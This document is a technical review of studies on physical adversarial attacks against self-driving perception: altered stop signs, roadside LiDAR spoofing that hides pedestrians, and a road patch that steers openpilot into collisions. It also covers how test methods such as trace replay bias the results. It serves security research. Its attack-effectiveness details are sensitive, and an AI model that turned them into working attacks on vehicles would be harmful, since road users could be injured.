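For the 2022 *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues built PASS, a test platform that connects driving software to a simulator and uses real vehicles mainly to check and improve the simulation. As a demonstration, they simulated three published attacks that alter a stop sign's surface so that a detector misses it. They tried 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. Two attacks never made the car cross the stop line. The third did so only at 10 mph, although it hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres.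 By the time the car was that close, the tracking software had already registered the sign and kept it in memory.

The simulator drew these signs, so the result depends on whether a drawn sign affects the detector as a printed one would. Shen and colleagues used one of the attacks to compare detections in the simulator with detections in 20 real drives, and found an average correlation of 0.75. They consider that sufficient for this kind of attack. However, a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained, and it does not show whether the simulated detection rates were consistently too high or too low.

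In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, replaced the drawn signs with filmed ones in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed full-size attacked stop signs, put them up at the roadside, and filmed them with a phone from 4 to 45 metres away. They ran object detectors on the footage and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands, using at least 400 frames per band. In the simulator, their program read the sign's true position on every frame and randomly deleted detections at the rate measured for the car's current distance. If the attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the program deleted about 60% of detections there.

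Wang, Luo and colleagues put measured perception into a simulated car, the reverse of the Camry experiment, in which Sato and colleagues put simulated perception into a real one.

The reverse method mostly establishes the production premise, because the error rates were measured with a printed sign in real light. It also helps with the transfer premise. The program looks up the error rate for the car's current position, so a car that brakes early gets different outputs from one that does not. Containment is still an assumption, because the researchers modelled only the attack's effect on the camera's detections.

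Injecting a trace into a real car does not establish production or transfer. It does allow the test to use real steering control, a real vehicle and working safety features, which the reverse method has to simulate or leave out. Including Toyota's own sensors in the test also partly establishes containment.

The reverse method also has weaknesses. The researchers filmed with a phone rather than a car's camera, and only on sunny days. Random deletion also treats each frame as independent of the last. This matters because tracking software typically drops an object only after several misses in a row, six in one of the settings they tested. If a detector misses 10% of frames at random, the chance that it misses any given six in a row is one in a million, but the chance is far higher if the same misses come in bursts.

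### Why the simulated cars still stopped

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested five pairings of an attack with a detector. The attacks hid the sign in an average of 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the pairing, but none caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The detection rates for the pairing with the highest average, which used the YOLOv2 detector, help explain how an attack can hide the sign in most frames without causing a violation.

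| Distance to the sign | Frames in which YOLOv2 found a normal sign | Frames in which it found the attacked sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71% is the average miss rate across all nine distance bands. Five of those bands lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 could not find a normal sign either. Averaged the same way, a normal sign would have a miss rate of 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, where the car has to decide whether to brake, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the normal one.

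Another pairing failed at the same critical distance. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, and at 15 to 20 metres the YOLOv3 detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracking software had registered it in time.

The researchers trace these failures to two modelling errors in the original attacks. First, the attacks' designers optimized their patterns over a range of sign sizes in the image and weighted every size equally. But a sign of width L at distance D appears with width s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. A car at constant speed covers equal distances in equal times, so the number of frames showing a sign of size s is proportional to 1/s², and most frames show a small, distant sign. Second, the designers chose the range of sizes without considering the car's braking distance or its tracking software. Hiding the sign has no effect before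 the detector could have found it or after the car has passed the last point at which it could stop.

Correcting both errors raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. For one attack at 35 mph, the rate rose from 0 to 100%. The original result therefore reflected how those attacks were designed, and stop signs remained vulnerable to better ones.

The result also depended on how hard the simulated car braked. Stopping from 35 mph takes about 20 metres at 6 m/s² and about 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². One of the original attacks hid the sign almost completely beyond 30 metres but seldom within 25. With the gentler braking, that attack caused violations in 20% of runs under one of the tracking settings tested and 50% under another. An older attack, a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign.

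An average success rate is poor support for the production premise, because the car's response depends on when the errors occur. If a tester had used the 71% score to justify injecting "no stop sign" throughout the approach, every car would have driven through, and the attack would have looked completely successful. With the printed sign, however, the perception outputs included a stop sign when the car needed to respond to it.

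### Attacked signs and commercial cars

Detectors that researchers can download may behave differently from those in cars on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, but success on one car is weak evidence about others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States.

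The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide signs, designing each pattern on two publicly available detectors because the carmakers' software is closed. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limit signs, which made five combinations of car and sign and 30 tests. Each test was run three times on a rooftop car park, at 5 mph and in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux, far brighter than in the dirty-road scale-model test. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

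Twenty-eight of the 30 tests showed no effect. The other two were both stop sign attacks on the same car, and each succeeded in all three runs. That gives a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred these attacks from one academic detector to another. The published rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work on the cars. One of the two successful attacks had a rate of only 18.9% in its original paper, while the attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

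Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the way the cars store signs may be the cause. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

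They expressed this as a formula. If an attack hides the sign with probability x in each period long enough for the car to register it, and the approach contains m such periods, the attack succeeds overall with probability xᵐ. An attack that shows a false sign with the same probability per period succeeds overall with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If x is 50% and m is 5, hiding the sign succeeds about 3% of the time and showing a false one about 97%. Applied to the rates measured at each distance, the full formula lowered the estimate of one attack's average success from 56.8% to 6.6%.

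Under the formula, the attacks were also less likely to succeed at the slow test speed than they would be at higher speeds. If a car registers a sign within one second, an attack has to hide the sign for about 13 one-second periods while the car covers 30 metres at 5 mph, but for only about two at 35 mph. With x at 50%, the chance of hiding the sign throughout would be roughly one in 10,000 at 5 mph and one in four at 35 mph. Some attacks that failed on the rooftop might therefore do better on a road.

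Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. All six attacks also failed on the one car that did not retain signs, and two succeeded on a car that did retain them. The patterns may not have fooled most of the carmakers' detectors.

That possibility limits what the study implies about the dirty road patch. Sato and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows openpilot's network in full and designs the patch for it, which should make success much more likely than with a pattern designed for another network. The 6.67% shows how far a published success rate can be from the result on a particular car, even when the attack is physically present, but it doesn't estimate how often their patch would work.

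### Physical attacks that exist only in the data

Recent studies still often represent physical attacks digitally. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests what it calls a universal physical patch on recorded driving logs. For one driving model, the patch raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. This measures how the model responds to altered data but does not show that a printed patch would alter a camera's images in the same way. *AD²* imitates an acoustic attack on a camera's image stabilizer by blurring the images directly, without involving the stabilizer.

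Such imitations can be accurate, and researchers can check them against real attacks. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, studied electromagnetic interference that produces colored stripes in a camera's images. They took 300 images that other researchers had made with real interference, covering 100 scenes at three levels of severity. They simulated stripes on the same 100 scenes, matching the number and position of the real ones, and ran several object detectors on both sets. The detectors' loss of accuracy did not differ significantly between real and simulated attacks in any of nine comparisons.

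That supports the simulation for still images, but finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing equivalence, especially with few detectors to compare. The researchers also copied the stripes' positions from real attacks, so they did not test whether a simulation could predict where stripes would appear or how they would change from frame to frame in a moving car.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), by contrast, runs its tests on physical hardware and cites the 2023 stop-sign result as a central reason.

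### Lasers aimed at a moving car

The best evidence that a physical attack can work at driving speed concerns LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Early attempts showed that an attack can easily reach a sensor without producing the intended output. In one experiment, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) replayed recorded spoofing signals to Apollo. The signals added points to the LiDAR data, but Apollo detected no obstacle because a real vehicle produces a much wider and denser group of points.

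In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that tracks an approaching car's LiDAR and fires laser pulses at it from up to 110 metres away. They drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road toward a pedestrian standing two metres outside the lane. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured how often the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software.

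With the first LiDAR tested, the attack at 60 km/h hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 30 metres and in 96% of frames between 20 and 30 metres. The paper uses 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the software found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, so the attack caused the misses in that range. Speed made little difference, with a success rate of 97% between 20 and 30 metres at 10 km/h.

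They also tested a modified attack on a second LiDAR, which has a feature that makes spoofing harder. As with the stop signs, the success rates mean little until one subtracts how often the detector misses without an attack. Between 20 and 30 metres at 60 km/h, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without any attack, so by this measure the attack had no effect there. Between 40 and 50 metres, the attack raised the miss rate from 30% to 100%.

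Driving software did not control the car in these high-speed runs. The researchers tested software-controlled driving on a different vehicle, a development platform that ran the open-source program Autoware and used a different LiDAR model and detection method. Without the attack, this vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. With the attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it. The researchers set the speed at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the test site. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of LiDAR attacks with mirrors, also limited its real-world tests to low-speed maneuvers for safety.

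Keeping the device on target is easier in a slow test, but hiding the obstacle for long enough is harder. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle that needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h needs only about 14 centimetres from 5 km/h. The attack therefore has to keep the obstacle hidden almost until contact, at distances where it was least reliable in the roadside tests.

In the Autoware test, a physical attack changed the sensor's readings, the vehicle's own software acted on them, and a collision followed, so no one had to assume that the attack could produce the outputs. The Camry test did not link a physical attack to the outputs, but it ran at nine times the speed.

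## Replaying a fixed recording into a moving car

Openpilot represents lane lines as positions relative to the car. If the car drifts 30 centimetres toward a line that was 1.8 metres to its left, the line is then 1.5 metres to its left. A trace of lane lines is therefore correct only for a car following the path on which it was recorded, and the transfer premise depends on the Camry having stayed close enough to the simulated car's path.

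On a straight road, suppose a car is a distance e to the left of the lane's middle and points at an angle ψ to the left of the lane's direction. For small angles in radians, the middle of the lane at a distance d ahead then lies about e + ψd to the car's right. If the simulated car was at e′ and ψ′ in the same frame, its trace misplaces the lane by

(e − e′) + (ψ − ψ′)d

If the car's heading differs by 1° from the heading in the recording, the replayed lane is misplaced by 35 centimetres at a point 20 metres ahead. Live perception would detect that shift, and the controller would use it to straighten the car. During a replay, the lane lines stay as recorded, however far the car has turned.

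### How far a car can drift during a replay

Suppose the Camry is moving at 12.5 metres a second and points 1° away from the heading assumed in the trace. Uncorrected, it drifts sideways at 12.5 × sin 1°, or 0.22 metres a second. Sato and colleagues counted a sideways movement of 0.285 metres as a success on local roads, because a Toyota RAV4 in the middle of a 2.7-metre lane can move that far before it touches the line. The drift alone would cover that distance in 1.3 seconds. It would reach 0.41 metres in 1.9 seconds, roughly how long the simulated local-road attack would take at the Camry's speed.

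One degree is probably high for a car that lane centering has already steadied. But the researchers mention that openpilot engaged at different times in different runs, so in some runs it may have had little time to straighten the car before the trace began.

A constant sideways pull has a different effect because it keeps turning the car. A road that slopes to one side, for example, can act like a slightly turned steering wheel. In a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and a 15:1 steering ratio, an uncorrected 1° turn of the steering wheel causes about 12 centimetres of drift after 1.9 seconds and 52 centimetres after four. Short replays are much safer than long ones because the drift grows with the square of time.

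Timing errors mostly shift the car's position along the road relative to the trace. If the tester starts the trace 0.25 seconds late, the car receives every frame about three metres too far down the road. On a straight, uniform road, this changes where the swerve happens but hardly affects the steering. A speed error affects both the location and the size of the swerve. A car travelling at 27 mph instead of 28 falls 0.85 metres behind the trace in 1.9 seconds and swerves about 7% less.

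Sato and colleagues partly attributed the Camry's mix of frontal and side collisions to differences in when the attack began. A patch stuck to the road would remove those differences, because it always starts in the same place. So some of the variation across the ten runs probably came from the test method, and a real patch might have caused mostly one type of collision.

### Whether the error helps or hinders the attack

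Replay can make an attack look stronger than it is. If the Camry turned more sharply than the simulated car for the same steering angle, it would drift further left than the simulated car did, and the real lane would shift further right in the camera's view. Even with a patch on the road, the network's output might reflect some of that shift, and the controller would then steer less sharply. The fixed trace doesn't include this correction.

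A fixed recording can also make an attack look weaker. As the simulated car swerved left, the lane moved right in its view. If the patched network detected some of that movement, the trace includes corrections timed to the simulated car's drift. A Camry that responded more slowly would receive those corrections before it had drifted far enough to need them. A real patch would have kept bending the detected lane lines as viewed from the Camry's actual position.

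The size of either effect depends on how much information about the real lane survives the attack. In the scale-model test, the requested steering angle varied by less than 3° across camera positions in the lane. This may be because the patch largely overrides the car's real position, in which case the replay left out little correction. However, a controller close to its limits would give similar readings. Sato and colleagues report the angle without a patch at only one position, so there is no baseline for how much the angle normally changes with position.

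All ten runs ended in a collision, so random differences in starting position and heading were probably small compared with the distance to the boxes. But a sloping road or the wrong steering ratio in the simulation would shift every run the same way, and repeating the test would not reveal the error.

### Patches designed with and without the car's motion

Sato and colleagues also had to account for the car's path when they designed the patch. They had recordings of ordinary drives, but a car under attack leaves the recorded path within a second. Their design software therefore used a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where each steering decision would take it, then shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match.

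They compared this with a common alternative that optimizes a patch for a single frame, using many random positions and viewing angles. For each scenario, they ran this method on every frame that showed the whole patch, usually the first four, and kept the best result. They also tested plain white lines drawn on the road, again keeping the best result for each scenario. Each method could use the same area.

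| Length of the patch area | Success with the car's motion modelled | Success with single-frame design | Success with drawn lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The gap is large at every length. Sato and colleagues attribute it to modelling how the attack moves the car, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The single-frame method ignored the car's response and also optimized for only one moment, while the other method used the whole sequence. They don't report a patch optimized over many frames along a fixed path, which would have separated the two effects.

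The researchers also tested how well a finished patch works when the car strays from the expected path. They added random position errors at every control step, a hundred times a second, and recalculated the camera frames as the car moved. With errors of up to 1.2 centimetres per step, the car was about 34 centimetres from the path used in the design, and the attack still succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios. With errors of up to 9.6 centimetres, the car was a metre from that path, and the attack succeeded in 95%.

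The result for the largest errors is hard to interpret because the noise itself may have caused some of the successes. Left uncorrected, errors of that size typically add up to about half a metre sideways after 0.8 seconds, which is more than the local-road threshold. Sato and colleagues do not report how far the noise moved a car with no patch. The smallest errors would add only about six centimetres, so the result for those is better evidence that the patch still works when the car takes a different path.

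This makes the Camry result more believable. If the Camry drifted 30 centimetres from the simulated path, the injected lane lines were wrong in detail, but a real patch would probably still have pulled the car the same way. However, the evidence comes from digitally altered images, so it also depends on the production premise.

### Recordings also fix the speed

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) ran into another limit of recorded data when they tested a defence against the dirty road patch. Their paper, *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, describes a version of openpilot modified to plan more cautiously when its confidence in the lane lines falls. They first tested it on recorded highway images, shifting the frames to follow the car's calculated path, as Sato and colleagues had done. The defence reduced the sideways deviation by about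 67%.

But the defence was also meant to brake when confidence fell, and the recording had fixed the speed and frame rate. Jiao and colleagues say this is why they moved to a closed-loop simulation, where the defence reduced the deviation by 55% to 91%, depending on the patch. The simulated car drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres with the unmodified software and 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the defence.

A trace replayed by the clock has the same weakness in a real car. If a defence brakes, the trace continues at its original pace, so the car receives lane lines for places it has not yet reached. The defence could then fail the test because it slowed the car, as it was designed to do.

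### Driving software tested in and out of the loop

Software engineers have measured how much the results of open-loop and closed-loop tests differ. In an open-loop, or *offline*, test, a network processes recorded images, and the tester compares its outputs with the correct ones. In a closed-loop, or *online*, test, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and its decisions change the images it receives next.

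In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three publicly available steering networks both offline and online in 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its steering error averaged less than 2.5°, and online if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre of the lane.

| Network | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Scenarios in which the tests disagreed |
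|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 40 | 1 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 57 | 0 | 63% |
| Komanda | 53 | 1 | 60% |

In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the offline test gave the more optimistic result. The two exceptions were borderline cases on short roads, where the road ended before the car could drift further. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, but the errors accumulated and the car moved more than 1.5 metres from the middle of the lane.

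The exact percentages depend on the pass marks. Ul Haq and colleagues chose the offline limit of 2.5° by calculating how far off course a car at 30 km/h would have to point to move one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. This treats a steering error as a fixed heading error, but a persistent steering error keeps turning the car. A stricter offline limit would have removed some of the disagreements. But the underlying measurements were weakly correlated whatever the pass marks, at less than 0.5 for each network.

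The researchers then looked for conditions, such as road shape or weather, under which the cheaper offline test could replace the online one. No rule they found was more than 71% accurate at predicting when the two tests would agree. Similarly, according to *Mind the Gap!* (2021), average prediction error cannot show how a series of small mistakes leads to a failure.

Closing the loop can reverse the ranking of lane detectors. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) tested four detectors against three attacks, first on single images and then with openpilot's steering control in the loop. On single images, LaneATT was the most accurate detector without an attack and under two of the three attacks. With the loop closed, the attacks pushed the car out of its lane in 88% to 98% of scenarios when it used LaneATT, which was the most vulnerable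 detector, or tied for most vulnerable, under every attack. PolyLaneNet, the least accurate detector on normal images, was the most robust, with the car leaving its lane in 43% to 78% of scenarios.

The scoring method explains part of this reversal. It counted a point on a lane line as wrong if it was more than 20 pixels off, even when the whole line ran parallel to the real one and would have kept the car straight. The two tests also used different sets of images, and PolyLaneNet's tendency to draw straight lines probably helped it on highways.

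In a larger follow-up, *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) found no significant correlation between the usual per-image scores and closed-loop driving under attack. They also devised a substitute for closed-loop testing that needs little computation. It moves a simulated car according to the detection from one frame, then has the car follow the true lane for the rest of a short drive. The substitute correlated significantly with the closed-loop result, with and without an attack, so even a small amount of simulated movement made a per-frame measurement more informative.

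Open-loop tests can predict closed-loop results when they use a suitable metric. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for path-planning software. Average distance from a human driver's path did not significantly predict closed-loop performance, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems. A score based on collisions, staying on the road and making progress was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Some rankings still differed, and the system ranked third in the open-loop test came fifth in the closed-loop test. The 0.90 figure is uncertain because it is based on so few systems and on scores collected from different papers.

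*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives a structural reason why open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. An open-loop test evaluates software in situations produced by someone else's driving, whereas in a closed-loop test the software's own driving produces them.

In the Camry replay, unlike in an offline test, the car moved, so steering errors accumulated into a change of position. That change did not affect later perception, however, because the recording was fixed. These disagreement rates therefore don't estimate the error in the Camry runs, but they do show that plausible outputs in each frame are weak evidence of where a car will end up, particularly over a long run.

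### Four ways to make the injected signal respond

A tester can restore some or all of the missing feedback. The four repairs below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Repair | What it restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add the attack's offset to live outputs | Correction for the real car's position and heading | A second, unattacked trace, and an assumption that the offset is the same at every position |
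| Index the trace by position instead of time | Correct placement along the road, at any speed | A reliable measure of distance and a fixed starting point |
| Feed the real car's pose to a simulator | The full effect of position, heading and speed on perception | Precise positioning, a matching virtual road and fast rendering |
| Draw the attack into live camera frames | The same, with real images of everything except the patch | Precise positioning, image processing in the car and added delay |

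To add an offset, the tester runs the network twice over the same simulated drive, with the patch and without it, keeping the car on the same path both times. The difference between the two outputs is the attack's contribution to each frame, and the injected value becomes

live output + (attacked output − unattacked output)

If the tester adds the bend to the live network's lane lines, the lines still shift normally as the Camry moves. The car already runs this network, so the method needs little new equipment. A tester who keeps the fixed trace can still log the live outputs to see how far the car departed from the simulated path.

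Addition works less well for the network's confidence scores, because the sum can fall outside the range of values the network could produce. Those scores affect the steering, and Jiao and colleagues found that confidence dropped sharply as the car approached a patch.

The offset method also assumes that the patch shifts the detected lane without hiding where the real one is. If the patch instead overrides the real lane, as the scale-model readings may suggest, the method adds corrections that the attack would have suppressed, and so understates the attack's effect. A fixed trace errs in the other direction because it contains no live correction. Running both would help test whether missing feedback explains the collisions, which would be unlikely if the Camry hit the boxes either way.

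Indexing the recording by position instead of time fixes the timing errors. When the car has travelled 25 metres, the program plays the frame recorded 25 metres from the start, rather than playing frame 40 after two seconds. A late start or a change of speed no longer moves the attack along the road, and if a defence brakes the car, the replay slows down too. Openpilot already receives the car's speed, so a tester can calculate the distance from that, but a 1% error in speed still misplaces the attack by 25 centimetres after 25 metres. Recorded frames are about 60 centimetres apart at 28 mph, so the program has to interpolate between them.

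Choosing recorded outputs by the car's position along the road doesn't correct for sideways drift. The tester could also record outputs for a grid of sideways positions and headings, but the number of recordings grows quickly. The network also has memory, so two cars in the same place can get different outputs if they arrived by different routes. The 2023 stop-sign experiments avoided much of this problem because they needed only the chance of detecting a sign in each of a few distance bands.

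Feeding the car's position and heading to a simulator avoids the grid. The simulator draws the patched road as it would look from the Camry's current position, a copy of the network processes the image, and the lane lines it detects go into the car's software. The virtual road has to match the test site in width and curvature, and each image has to be ready within 50 milliseconds. The simulator in the dirty-road study could not run in real time, as a moving car requires. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates the *perception gap* between simulated and real sensors from the *actuation gap* between simulated and real vehicle movement. Using a real car removes the actuation gap, but the rendered images still leave a perception gap.

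Drawing the attack into live camera frames narrows the perception gap too. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) drew virtual pedestrians and obstacles into the live camera view of a small electric vehicle. The system combined motion sensors with satellite positioning, corrected to centimetre level, to work out where each object should appear. A stereo camera measured depth so that real objects could hide virtual ones, and a graphics processor in the vehicle added shading and shadows. The team tested it on a closed track, with a safety driver at the wheel and a lookout outside.

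Delay is the main obstacle to using this method at the Camry's speed. One of the two driving programs in the *Sim-on-Wheels* tests planned its braking 0.2 seconds ahead to allow for delays in the simulation and driving software. The other drove at two metres a second, a speed at which a car travels 40 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. At the Camry's 28 mph, it would travel 2.5 metres. The added delay could also make the steering less stable, and a tester would need to run the clean-road trials through the same image processing to measure that effect.

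A road patch is simpler to draw than a pedestrian, because it is flat and doesn't move. Sato and colleagues' design software already drew patches into recorded frames and adjusted them for the car's movement, though not in real time. Drawing the patch live in the Camry would have let the researchers run it through the car's own version of the network, with its memory of earlier frames intact, and test defences that inspect the image. They would still have needed the scale model or a full-size patch to test the effects of printing, sunlight and the lens.

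## What the other sensors and safety features see

Two road patches could make openpilot detect the same bent lane lines in every frame, yet differ in what else they affect. Suppose the first affects only openpilot, while the second also confuses the separate camera that Toyota's emergency braking relies on, so the car fails to recognize an obstacle ahead. The car might still brake in time on the first patch but would not on the second. A tester would inject the same trace for both patches and get the same result, because the lane lines are the same. The containment premise is that a real patch would fool only openpilot.

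Toyota's guide to the 2020 Camry lists the Toyota Safety Sense P package, which combines a single camera with a millimetre-wave radar in the front grille emblem, according to *Pre-Collision System for Toyota Safety Sense* (2016). I-CAR, which trains collision repairers, notes that Toyota's braking, cruise control and lane functions often share these two sensors. During the injected runs, both saw a real road with no patch on it.

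A real patch would have been visible to both Toyota's camera and openpilot's. The radar would probably have been unaffected, since a printed pattern hardly changes how a surface reflects radio waves. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly attacks the sensors separately, with eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar. Attacking one sensor at a time is reasonable for a camera and a radar, but harder to justify for two cameras viewing the same stretch of road.

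If a patch hid an obstacle from Toyota's camera, the real attack would be more dangerous than the injected one. But a patch could also set off the brakes and slow the car before it reached the boxes. Toyota's precautions for 2019 and newer models warn that the brakes may operate unnecessarily when the system mistakes patterns or paint on the road for an object.

The patch would most likely do neither. Its pattern was optimized to bend the lane lines that openpilot's network detects, and such patterns often fail on other networks. However, Sato and colleagues report no test of Toyota's system with the patch in view.

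### Emergency braking with a shared or separate camera

Zhou and colleagues' 2025 cruise-control study provides the closest direct evidence on containment. In their simulations, a car running openpilot at 60 mph approached a slower vehicle from 75 metres behind. The attack altered the camera images to make that vehicle seem further away than it was. With no safety features and no driver, all 1,000 runs ended in a collision.

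The researchers then added a simulated driver, limits on openpilot's commands and, in some runs, automatic emergency braking. They also compared the image attack with attacks that overwrote openpilot's acceleration commands.

| What the attack altered | Emergency braking | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Off, or sharing the attacked camera | 82.6% |
| Camera images | On, with its own unattacked camera | 48.7% |
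| Commands, replayed from the image attack | On, with unaltered images | 34.5% |
| Commands, chosen to stay within safety limits | On, with unaltered images | 20.3% |
| Commands, chosen to stay within safety limits | Off | 81.9% |

Emergency braking that shared the attacked camera was no better than having none. When the braking system had its own camera, it intervened in every run, but nearly half the runs still ended in a collision. Zhou and colleagues explain that the attack changed the car's motion gradually, so the system braked too late.

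For the replay, the researchers recorded the commands that openpilot had issued during the image attack and fed them into new runs. The braking system still used openpilot's camera, but the images were now genuine, so it could detect the true distance. The collision rate fell from 82.6% to 34.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to safety interventions triggering earlier and more easily.

The replay didn't fool the braking system, but that probably explains only part of the drop of 48 percentage points. Braking also wasn't fooled when the image attack ran live and braking had its own camera, and the rate then fell by only 34 points. The remaining 14 may come from the replay, because recorded commands can't adapt to a new run as a live attack can. Zhou and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

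The replay also overwrote control commands, which come one step later in the chain than the perception outputs Sato and colleagues overwrote in the Camry. If emergency braking uses openpilot's estimate of the distance ahead, as it could in the simulation, a false distance injected at the perception output would corrupt the braking system's input, but a false acceleration command would not. Zhou and colleagues designed an attack on the network's output, but they report only that it changed the predicted distance more conspicuously than the image attack. They give no collision rate for it, so 34.5% is not an estimate of what output injection would have achieved.

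On the Camry, emergency braking doesn't use openpilot's outputs, so injection at either level doesn't fool it. If a physical attack also fools the braking system, a test that injects only into openpilot will make the attack look weaker than it is. The direction of this error generalizes, but its size doesn't, because the size depends on how the attack affects braking and on what the car is about to hit.

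In the simulation, malicious software altered one camera's images and could not reach the other's, but a physical patch on the road would be in view of both cameras, even if their electronics were separate. Zhou and colleagues looked up the braking sensors of ten car models that openpilot supports and found that seven used both camera and radar. The radar gives those cars some independent information, but the patch would still appear in their camera images.

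### Injecting errors at the network's output

Chen and colleagues ran the missing test at the perception output in their 2025 study of safety interventions, but only in simulation. Like Sato and colleagues, they overwrote outputs to simulate physical patches, one on the back of a vehicle and one on the road. They took the error sizes from earlier attack studies. For the vehicle patch, they added 10 to 38 metres to the distance openpilot detected, with larger errors at closer range. For the road patch, they changed openpilot's target steering curvature by 3%.

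The simulated car ran openpilot 0.9.7 at 50 mph in six traffic scenarios, with 120 runs for each type of attack. Without safety features or a driver, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each intervention prevented.

| Intervention | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB using openpilot's attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
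| AEB using independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits and AEB using independent data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

In the distance attack, testers would conclude that emergency braking prevents every collision if they assume it has clean data, but only about one in five if they assume it receives the same false distance.

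The steering attack gives nearly the same result whether or not AEB receives the attacked data. This attack changed only the curvature, so the data still contained the correct distance to the vehicle ahead. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether containment matters less for lane centering, or what would happen if a road patch also disturbed the braking camera.

AEB prevented some steering accidents only because the car was also closing on a vehicle ahead. Braking for that vehicle stopped the car before it left its lane. The Camry had no vehicle ahead, so such braking would not have helped it.

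The two simulation studies also found different results for braking that the attack does not deceive. This braking prevented every accident from the distance attack in Chen and colleagues' runs, but Zhou and colleagues' full set of interventions prevented only 51.3% of collisions. The studies used different simulators, speeds, openpilot versions and methods of choosing the false distances. Zhou and colleagues had checked their simulated braking only at speeds up to 58 km/h (36 mph), well below the 60 mph used in the attacks. Neither percentage is a good prediction for a particular car.

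Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results come only from simulation. Even without an attack, openpilot had accidents in 12 of their 120 runs, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. Some of the accidents in the attacked runs might therefore have happened anyway.

### A collision test with a Lexus

Zhou and colleagues also tested their image attack on a real 2020 Lexus NX running openpilot 0.8.9. They built a dummy car from PVC pipe to the dimensions of a BMW, attached a picture of a car's rear end to it, and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres away with its cruise speed set to 28 mph, as in the Camry test.

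Without the attack, openpilot recognized the dummy and followed it at a safe distance at about 5 mph. With the attack, the Lexus drove into the dummy. The researchers report that the emergency braking system activated and gave its warning about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision. They do not report how many runs they made.

This test avoids some of the assumptions behind the Camry result. The network processed altered images from the moving car, so the false distances changed as the car approached. The imagined attacker had malicious software on the openpilot device and altered only openpilot's input, so it was realistic for the Lexus's own sensors to detect an unaltered scene.

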